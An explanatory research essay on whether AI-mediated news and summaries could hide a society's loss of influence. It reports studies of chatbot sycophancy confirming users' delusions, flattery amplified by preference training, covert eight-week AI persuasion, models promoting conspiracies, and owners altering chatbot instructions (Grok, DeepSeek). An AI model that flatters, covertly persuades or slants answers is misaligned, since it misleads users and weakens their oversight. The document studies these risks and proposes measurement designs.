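Marchal and colleagues expect agents to learn from a user's email, calendar and documents, and perhaps to anticipate what the user needs before being asked. This would remove a small safeguard, because a person who types a question can tell when the answer doesn't address it. Someone who receives a morning briefing has no question to compare it with. If the agent leaves out a report on how rarely the city council changes a draft, the reader can't tell from the briefing that anything is missing.

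The same researchers imagine AI agents as archivists that reorganise records and so affect what people can easily find later. The student who might discover ten years of unchanged drafts would then depend on how an AI system had filed them. But an agent could also do that student's work. A resident could ask one to check every council vote for amendments and report the trend each year, which few people would do by hand.

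### How much still bypasses AI

Many Americans still get news from older media. *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reported that 63% of US adults get news from television at least sometimes. The share who do so often is 31% and has hardly changed in recent years, while 12% often get news from radio and 6% from printed newspapers or magazines. More people, 88%, get news from digital devices, but much of that is direct reading. According to Pew figures reported by RIA Novosti, 21% of Americans name news websites and apps as their main source.

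These figures allow a rough estimate of the model's m. Let a be the share of information that people receive straight from AI, and let w be the share of everything else that AI wrote or summarised at an earlier stage. Then

m = a + (1 − a)w.

If the 15% of Americans who at least sometimes get news from chatbots got all of it there, and the 12% who name search engines as their main source read only AI summaries, a would be 0.27. With w at 0.09, the estimate for newspapers, m would be about 0.34. This leaves out people who use search as a second source or chatbots only rarely, but it also overstates how much of their news occasional chatbot users get from chatbots. The true figure is probably well below a third, and less than half of the model's 0.71.

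With w at 0.09, people would need to get 68% of their information directly from AI for m to reach 0.71. If AI wrote or summarised half of everything else, 42% would be enough. A society could therefore depend on AI for most of its information even while most of what people read and watched still came from newspapers and broadcasters.

### Errors, and what summaries leave out

The effect of getting information through AI depends on how the AI changes it. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common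 fault, and 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems such as missing or misleading attribution. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20%, and 14% lacked important context.

Those rates describe assistants from mid-2025, which much more capable systems have since replaced. The graders worked for broadcasters that compete with these assistants for audiences. They also didn't test human-written summaries in the same way, so the study can't show how much worse the assistants were than people working to a deadline. The study is more useful for identifying the kinds of fault to look for.

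The argument's second premise requires faults that lean towards reassurance, and most of these have no obvious lean that way. Out-of-date answers are an exception. Some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death, and a system that describes last year's world will understate any steady loss of influence, because people had lost less of it last year. A lag of a few months would hide little of a process that takes decades, but a chatbot that described how councils work from textbooks written before AI could be years out of date.

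Omissions matter more here than false statements, because readers can check a statement against a record but cannot check a fact they never learn about. For example, a 900-word article about a council meeting might mention in its tenth paragraph that members have not amended a staff draft for three years. A three-point summary could accurately cover the vote, the cost and the residents' complaints, yet leave out the only sentence about the members' influence. A human editor might also cut that paragraph, but if it was published, readers who opened the article would at least have a chance to see it.

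Researchers must decide what a good summary should contain before they can count omissions. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied the narrower question of whether AI summaries keep the limits that scientists place on their findings. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to draw a broader conclusion than the original. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made this more likely.

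The same tendency may not carry over from scientific papers to council reports, and newer models may do better. If it did carry over, it would often remove the details that show who made a decision. For example, "Members said they had reviewed this draft" could become "members review drafts", which turns one group's account of one occasion into a fact about how the city works. The broader sentence would be unintentionally reassuring, because official accounts tend to describe institutions as working properly, and the doubts appear in the qualifications.

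### Comparison with editors, search rankings and feeds

People have always received the news through some kind of filter. Newspaper editors left out most of what happened each day, and in places with one paper and a few television channels, editors could keep a subject out of public life altogether. Search engines later decided which pages people saw first, and social media then tailored the selection to each user. One in five American adults now regularly gets news on TikTok, and among those under 30 the share has risen from 9% in 2020 to 39% (Matsa, 2026, *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok*).

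A machine-learning system chooses what appears in a TikTok feed, so the feed counts as AI-mediated information, which is defined to include selection. If the 19% of Americans who name social media as their main news source got all their news from such feeds, including them would raise the same generous estimate of m from about a third to about a half. Anyone who quotes a figure for how much news comes through AI should therefore say whether it includes selection or only writing.

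The difference matters because a feed usually leaves each item as its author made it. A video about the council may never reach a resident, but if it does, the resident can see who posted it and read the replies. A search page shows several headlines, which may disagree. An AI answer merges its sources into a single account and can leave out their disagreements. The Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI* describes this as information that no longer needs a container such as an article or a bulletin. The container helped people check claims because it carried a byline, a date and sometimes a correction. Its loss also hurts the publishers who pay for reporting, whose traffic from Google search fell by a third in the year to November 2025.

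One clear advantage of chatbots over the older filters is that readers can question them. Readers couldn't ask a newspaper who had drafted an ordinance it reported on, or have it compare its report with a rival's. About a third of people who use chatbots for news do so because AI can compile stories from different outlets, and a similar share use it to translate news into their own language. A resident who asked how often the council amended its drafts might quickly learn more than from years of local headlines, but would have to suspect something before asking.

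AI answers are also harder for outsiders to inspect. Every reader of a newspaper received the same paper, so a rival or an angry reader could point out a story the editor had ignored. Feeds made this harder by showing different things to different people. With AI, even the wording can vary with the user's history and how they phrase the question. Two neighbours who ask about the same council may get different accounts and never find out. A journalist who wanted to know what the town had been told would have to ask residents for their chat histories, much as Hsieh had to ask for Spell's.

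## How far can AI change what people believe?

A company that runs a chatbot already holds the chat histories that such a journalist would have to request. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has used its own chat histories to study how conversations might leave people worse off. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the paper's four authors, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

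### Distortion that nobody intends

The researchers rated each conversation for disempowerment potential, the risk that a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not their own, or acts against their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If the chatbot describes the forest as degraded scrubland, it distorts the person's view of reality. If it pressures them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, it distorts their value judgement. If they ask it to write their comment for the public consultation and the comment doesn't say what they think, it distorts their action.

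AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. For reality distortion, a chatbot would be rated "mild" for letting a wrong statistic pass, "moderate" for backing a questionable belief, and "severe" for confirming a delusion or making up information. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a loose test, because moderate and severe are only one level apart, so the results are a better guide to rough scale than to exact counts.

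Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300 according to Anthropic's summary. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software development, where fewer than 1% showed moderate or severe potential of any kind. That figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for society and culture, the category closest to politics.

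Usually the distortion began when a user brought a suspicion, Claude agreed with it, and the user built on the agreement. Claude rarely caused it by inventing facts. Some users thought that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. This is sycophancy, and its direction depends on what the user already believes. Someone who believes that the local council is firmly in charge will probably hear that it is.

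Sycophancy therefore only partly supports the argument's second premise. It makes people slower to change their minds, but it doesn't push everyone towards reassurance, which the premise requires. If most people start out believing that voters and their representatives run things, a chatbot that agrees with them will help maintain that belief after it has stopped being true.

In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, and some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anyone who acted on a false belief later and never mentioned it. They consider their figures for actual harm a probable lower bound.

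The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. This trend comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The timing roughly matches the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and a change of model alone would have produced a sudden jump. People were also having more conversations about personal matters, but the share rose within those subjects too.

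Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or disempowering conversations may have become a larger share of the feedback without becoming more common, because models make fewer basic mistakes and so get fewer thumbs-down ratings for them. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

### How approval can teach a chatbot to flatter

Claude users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. This was true even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had followed Claude's advice and acted against their own values, and many of those users said they regretted it. People can only give a low rating for harm they have noticed, so ratings are a poor way to detect false beliefs.

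These ratings matter because developers have long used people's preferences to train chatbots. They show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers. They then train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that the preference model scores its answers highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with its users.

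A little mathematics shows how a slight preference can become a strong habit. In the standard method, the preference model gives each answer a score, r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 55% of the time. The gap between the two answers' scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.20/β), where β sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot began by giving each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, so it flatters about 88% of the time. The numbers are invented, but any training of this kind favours the answer that scores best, so it can turn a narrow majority among people into near-uniform behaviour in a chatbot.

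Companies now combine this method with others, such as training on written principles, and a preference model can also learn to reward honesty. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best answer to each prompt. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. The preference model therefore did not push Claude towards flattery, as raw thumbs-up data might have, but it did not reduce disempowering answers either.

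This evidence comes from one company's chatbot and models that are now a year old. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different users, so their rates would probably differ. But any company that judges its chatbot by how much people like each answer has an incentive to make it agreeable.

### AI against champion debaters

Someone using AI to change minds can do much more than flatter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared how well leading AI models and skilled people persuade. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

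The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The human persuaders also included professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm and members of the public who had done best in a persuasion tournament.

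| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This reduced the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it. The AI tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a person, at about 50 words every minute and a half.

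AI's lead in persuasion seems to come from how much information it gives. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was slowed down. Groups that made more claims, whether human or AI, changed more minds. Accuracy mattered little, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying and felt they had learned just as much.

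Other experiments also suggest that true claims do not reliably persuade people more than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told AI models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had corrected them. However, a later correction undid the damage, and telling a model to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

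AI can also shift beliefs without being told to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot told only to provide relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points on average, roughly as much as one told to persuade. A version that gave no facts reduced it by only about 4. If facts cause most of the effect, then a chatbot can influence people by choosing which facts to mention, even when each of them is true.

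People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, and so it persuaded them more. They seemed to see little point in trying to change the AI's position because they thought it was fixed.

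AI persuasion can affect what people do as well as what they say. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

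When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, nor was the effect of either AI or humans on donations. One conversation with an AI can therefore have a small effect on opinions that lasts most of a year.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

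*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Few people use a chatbot to have their politics changed, however. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist who co-wrote the paper, then worked with other colleagues to test something closer to ordinary use.

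In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

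Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a two-option question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues found that two months of small nudges had almost no effect when they came from a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. This is evidence against the idea that AI could change people's beliefs greatly through many nudges, each too slight to arouse suspicion. Their explanation is that a chatbot cannot force people into a political discussion. A user who asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets gives it few chances to argue for a policy, and someone who never mentioned the policy would have heard no argument about it at all, whereas the open conversation presented its whole case at once.

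Evidence from politics supports the same conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects on the US midterm elections and found very little. Only 1.7% of the voters that one campaign targeted with AI text messages replied. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls in key races by about four points. The polling comparison is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons, but the reply rate shows that it is hard to get voters to respond. Simon, the Oxford researcher who led the nine-country survey, likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still.

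That obstacle matters less for AI-mediated information, because someone who asks a chatbot what the council decided is already paying attention, while a campaign has to interrupt people. The eight-week experiment is therefore more relevant than the election results, since its participants were also willing users, but it still leaves several possibilities open.

The most obvious is time. Eight weeks is short compared with a process that might last decades, and nobody knows whether the effect would build up. If each further eight weeks added 1 point and none of it faded, opinion would move by 6.5 points in a year and by more than 30 in five years. But opinions do fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of AI's effect survived after about 10 months, which at a steady rate of decay means that about 70% survives each eight-week period. The total would then be

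1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 points,

however long the chatbot kept trying. These are rough figures that borrow the rate of fading from a different experiment, and repeated arguments may fade more slowly than a single conversation. Still, the gap between 3 points and 30 shows how much depends on a quantity that an eight-week study could not measure.

Trust might also grow with use, which would make long exposure more powerful. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people became more inclined to follow a chatbot's advice over repeated sessions, whether or not the researchers had personalised it. However, the increase was very small, and advice about one's own life differs from political argument.

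Rival sources may also have protected participants in the eight-week experiment, who could still read newspapers, watch television and talk to friends. A debate about economic policy reaches people in all those ways. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a correction undid the effect of a misleading chatbot, which suggests that other sources protect people when they are available. But hardly anyone reports on how often a council changes its staff's drafts, so a resident who got a misleading answer about that might never come across a better one.

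The hidden chatbot also had a harder task than the argument about disempowerment requires, because it argued against views that people already held. An AI that understated a loss of influence would mostly be telling people what they already believed, and it would succeed if they didn't change their minds. The experiment measured how far people's views moved, so it cannot show how well a chatbot could keep those views from changing. It also didn't test omission. A chatbot can leave out who drafted an ordinance without needing an opening in the conversation.

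Secrecy may help a persuader more than the tiny effect in that experiment suggests. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people a chatbot's actual instructions beforehand made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a simple label did little. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party just before it tried to correct a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. The warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28%. People can evidently resist a chatbot when they have a reason to, although in this case resisting helped them keep a mistaken belief. A politician could use the same kind of warning to discredit an AI system that accurately reported society's loss of influence.

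### When owners and governments change the answers

Unlike campaigns, the companies that build chatbots don't have to compete for influence over the chatbots' users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a political contest had equal access to the best models, these companies could tilt it by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Governments can pressure the companies to do the same. Several known cases involve changes to a chatbot's answers about politics.

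Two incidents involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found that it had been told to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed the instruction. That May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the company began publishing those instructions.

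China's government openly controls how AI services answer political questions. Its rules, in force since August 2023, require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In January 2025, some users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek saw it start to answer questions on sensitive subjects, such as free speech in China, and then replace the text with a refusal.

In 2025 research described in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), Urman and Makhortykh found that Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, declined to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. It also gave more false information about the Russian government in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. An ordinary user would have had little chance of noticing, because the difference appears only when someone asks the same question in more than one language. The comparison does not show the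 cause, which could have been political caution, weaker training in some languages, or both.

Most of these changes were clumsy. Grok's instructions were easy to extract and its replies were far off topic, while DeepSeek's answers vanished as people read them. The list of known cases probably leaves out subtler changes. If a company trained a model to describe some institution a little more kindly, there would be no odd instruction or refusal for people to find. Outsiders could detect the change only by asking many questions and comparing the answers with those of other models or earlier versions. The known cases are therefore good evidence that owners and governments can change political answers and sometimes get caught, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often this happens.

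A model might also favour AI even if nobody designed it to. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Kulveit and colleagues had language models choose between products, scientific papers and films from short descriptions, some written by people and some by AI. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. If the same bias affected news, an AI assistant might favour an AI-drafted official report over a resident's letter. But favouring a style of writing is different from favouring more power for AI, and the experiment did not test how a model would describe AI's effects on society.

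Researchers could easily test whether a chatbot is more lenient towards its own developer. They could describe an incident, such as a data leak or a broken promise on safety, and give the same account to several companies' models, changing only the name of the company at fault. If each model judged its own maker more leniently than the others did, that would be evidence of favouritism. Researchers could use the same method to test whether models play down AI's influence. They could give a model two accounts of a city council that adopts every draft unchanged, one in which a consultant writes the drafts and one in which an AI does, and check whether the model is less likely to describe the council as a rubber stamp when the AI writes them.

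### Measuring beliefs about collective influence

None of these researchers asked people how much say they have, as a group, over their council, economy or government. Sharma and colleagues' most common cases were about what other people in users' lives were thinking. The persuasion experiments dealt with policies, charities and conspiracy theories. Anyone who cites this research to show that AI could hide a loss of influence is assuming that AI affects beliefs about influence in the same way as those other beliefs.

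Findings about persuasion on policy issues may not apply to people's beliefs about their own influence. Most people have a view on immigration or taxes and have heard arguments on both sides, but few have ever estimated how often their representatives change a draft. That could make them easier to mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But people who rarely think about a subject rarely ask a chatbot about it, and the eight-week experiment suggests that a chatbot can do little unless asked.

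An experiment could measure this directly, and local government would be a good place to start because councils keep records. Researchers could use ten years of minutes from several dozen towns to calculate how often each council amended or rejected the drafts put before it. They would need some towns where that rate had fallen steeply and others where it had held steady, because an AI that alarmed everyone would look accurate if it were tested only in towns where the rate had fallen.

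They would then recruit residents to follow their own council for a year or more and randomly assign each to one of three groups. The first would read the minutes and local reporting. The second would question an ordinary AI assistant with access to the same documents. The third would use an assistant instructed always to report who wrote a proposal and whether members changed it. The study would not need planted false information, because the aim is to measure the effects of normal use.

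Every few months, residents would estimate how often their council changed drafts now and how often it had done so ten years earlier. The difference would give each person's perceived loss, P, to compare with the actual loss in the records, L. The researchers could fit

P = bL + cL²

separately for each group. If people saw the loss accurately, b would be 1 and c would be 0. If AI hid the same fraction of every loss, b would be below 1 and c would still be 0. A clearly negative c would mean that people missed a larger fraction of the loss as it grew, which is the pattern that stopped people from ever reacting in the toy model. In that model, b is 1 and c is −m, so residents who learned everything through AI would have a c of −1.

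The experiment would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the size that Velez and colleagues measured. Questioning the same people before and after would reduce that number. A smaller study could still rule out the large distortions that the toy model requires.

Researchers would also want to know why people got things wrong. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to study people's use of AI over time, describes systems that let users donate anonymised copies of their chats, and studies in which people keep diaries of their use. The chats would show whether the assistant left out the council's record or reported it to someone who didn't believe it, and how many residents never asked.

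Finally, the researchers would measure action, because AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always match, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. They could count how many people in each group went to a hearing or signed a petition to make the council review its drafts properly. They should also ask residents what they think their neighbours believe. If most people had noticed the decline but each thought that nobody else had, they might all do nothing.

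## Could reliance on a few AI systems make everyone miss the same things?

If a town council stops changing its drafts, most residents don't need to work that out for themselves, because one reporter or retired clerk can notice and tell them. A society can therefore manage with many poor sources of information, as long as they are poor in different ways. A newspaper that never reads the minutes and one that believes whatever the mayor says may each catch what the other misses. That protection disappears in a shared failure, when many sources miss the same thing because they depend on the same system.

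### Ten outlets and one shared system

As a hypothetical example, ten news outlets cover a region where councils are losing influence, and each has a 30% chance of spotting the trend. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

Now suppose that all ten use the same AI system to search and summarise council records. There is a 20% chance that the system hides the trend, perhaps because its summaries always drop the line about who drafted a proposal. In that case no outlet spots it. Otherwise, the outlets do as well as before. The chance that all ten miss the trend is now

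0.2 + (0.8 × 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.22.

| Arrangement | Chance that every outlet misses the trend |
|---|---|
| Ten independent outlets | 2.8% |
| Ten outlets that share an AI system | 22% |
| Twenty outlets that share it | 20% |
| Ten outlets that share it and one that doesn't | 16% |

Adding ten more outlets that use the same AI system barely reduces the risk that everyone misses the same things, because none of them can find what the system hides. Adding a single outlet that doesn't use it reduces the risk about three times as much, although that outlet is no better at its job than the others.

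The shared system also lowers each outlet's overall chance of spotting the trend from 30% to 24%. But most of the increase in the chance that all ten miss it comes from outlets failing together, since ten independent outlets with a 24% chance each would all miss the trend only 6.4% of the time.

Sharing an AI system can do harm even when it improves every outlet that uses it. Suppose the AI hides the trend 20% of the time and otherwise doubles each outlet's chance of noticing it, from 30% to 60%. Each outlet's overall chance rises to 48%, so every editor has a good reason to adopt the system. But the chance that all ten outlets miss the trend rises from 2.8% to 20%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the general point to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than separate, noisier judgements.

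A slow trend gives the outlets more than one chance to notice it. If they all switched to a new AI system every year, and each system's blind spots were unrelated to those of the others, there would be only about a 1% chance that all ten outlets missed the trend three years in a row. If each new system had the same blind spot as the last, the chance would stay at about 20%. The danger depends on how much AI systems share blind spots, across companies and from one generation to the next.

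### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those built by different companies.

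One pair of AI models, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A newsroom using one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have known this from the companies' names.

However, random choice is a low baseline for judging whether models agree too much. If a question has one tempting wrong answer and two silly ones, people who get it wrong will also mostly choose the tempting one. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excessive agreement depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researcher picks.

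Comparing models with people avoids part of this problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In earlier research, the usual figure for human forecasters was 0.1 to 0.3. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the correlation was just as high when Spiro left out the questions where this was most likely.

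A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent forecasters. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

By this formula, the three rival models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4. When the ten copies traded with each other in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy alone.

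Suppose five of the ten outlets move to a rival AI system that also has a 20% chance of hiding the trend. If the two systems' blind spots are unrelated, every outlet misses the trend about 11% of the time, half the earlier risk. If the blind spots have a correlation of 0.77, both systems hide the trend together about 16% of the time and the overall risk is about 20%, so competition between AI companies would barely reduce it. But nobody has measured the correlation for what models leave out of summaries, and it could be much lower than for forecasts.

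Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation much like the case of the ten outlets. Twenty employers ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Careful human recruiters would probably have agreed that some of them were unsuitable. The equivalent in news would be a fact that one model after another leaves out as too minor.

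Most of the models in these studies are now old. If more accurate models share more of their errors, newer ones may be even more alike in the errors they make. But they also make fewer errors, so shared failures could become more or less common.

Models still disagree. In the multiple-choice test, two models that were both wrong gave different answers 40% of the time. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes research on models that are equally accurate overall but reach opposite conclusions about particular people. Models from different countries may differ most on political subjects. An American chatbot can answer a question about free speech in China that a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss, and the Chinese chatbot's developer has no similar reason to protect the reputation of an American city council. Comparing the two chatbots could expose gaps caused by pressure on one developer, but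 not gaps in what has been published. No model could have described how Kingsland wrote its data centre rules while the only evidence was in the city manager's private chat history.

Shared errors don't always falsely reassure people, either. All three of Spiro's models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", so they expected more events than occurred. The models also seem to have learned some of their errors from people. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters were already too confident or too cautious about much the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87, but across only five topics). To the extent that models copy human blind spots, most people would have missed the same things without AI, and the added harm comes from losing the few who would have noticed them.

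### Are people's writing and opinions converging?

If relying on a few AI systems made people's ideas more alike, it would be harder to find someone who notices what others miss. AI models' writing is less varied than people's. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. It is less clear how much AI help makes people's writing more alike.

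*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with the early model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings. Only the essays written with InstructGPT were more alike and covered a narrower range of points than those written alone. The narrowing came almost entirely from the text InstructGPT contributed, since the sentences people wrote themselves were just as varied.

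*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food and festivals. AI suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like American writing, changing both what they described and how they described it. The experiment measured short pieces of writing on set topics, and it does not show that people went on to think alike.

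*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* connects this to how officials read letters from the public, since they often use a letter's quality as a rough sign of how much its writer cares and knows. If everyone polishes their letters with AI, that sign disappears, even though every letter is genuine. For example, a clerk's blunt, angry complaint that nobody on the council reads the drafts any more might once have stood out. After polishing, it could be one of 300 courteous requests for greater transparency.

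Evidence that opinions themselves are narrowing is weak. Spiro looked at 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Forecasts did not become less varied. They moved slightly towards what the models would have predicted, but their movement towards the correct answers explained this. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. It compared late 2022 with early 2023, when few people relied on AI. The forecasters, who used the site Metaculus, were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. The result is reassuring about experts at the start of the period, but it is limited evidence about ordinary users now.

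### When AI reads what AI wrote

AI systems increasingly take in text that other AI systems produced. Marchal and colleagues imagine a false story about a company spreading this way, and they warn that AI agents might even create such false agreement deliberately. A small calculation shows how badly false agreement can mislead readers.

Suppose a reader has no idea whether councils still make their own decisions, and any one source is right about this 70% of the time. If one article says they do, the odds that it is right are 7 to 3. If ten independent articles say so, the odds rise to about 4,800 to 1. But if all ten writers relied on the same AI summary, the odds are still 7 to 3, even though the reader sees the same ten articles.

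Errors can enter this chain through small omissions. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026) was drafted by AI and edited by Abu-Fadel for the trade site Media Copilot. It reports that 1% of the 68,000 Google searches in a Pew study ended with a click on a source cited in an AI summary. Pew's 1% referred only to visits to pages that had such a summary, and most searches didn't produce one. Either the AI or its editor could have dropped that qualification. An AI system that used this article to answer a question would repeat the broader claim, and a reader who saw it in both places might feel more confident about it.

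The effect is more serious if AI systems also train on each other's text. Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced little but repetitive text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse if the original human data stayed in the training set (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024). Developers have strong reasons to keep that data, so a complete collapse is unlikely. But old human writing only records how councils used to work, so knowledge of how they work now has to come from new observations, which AI-written text could outnumber.

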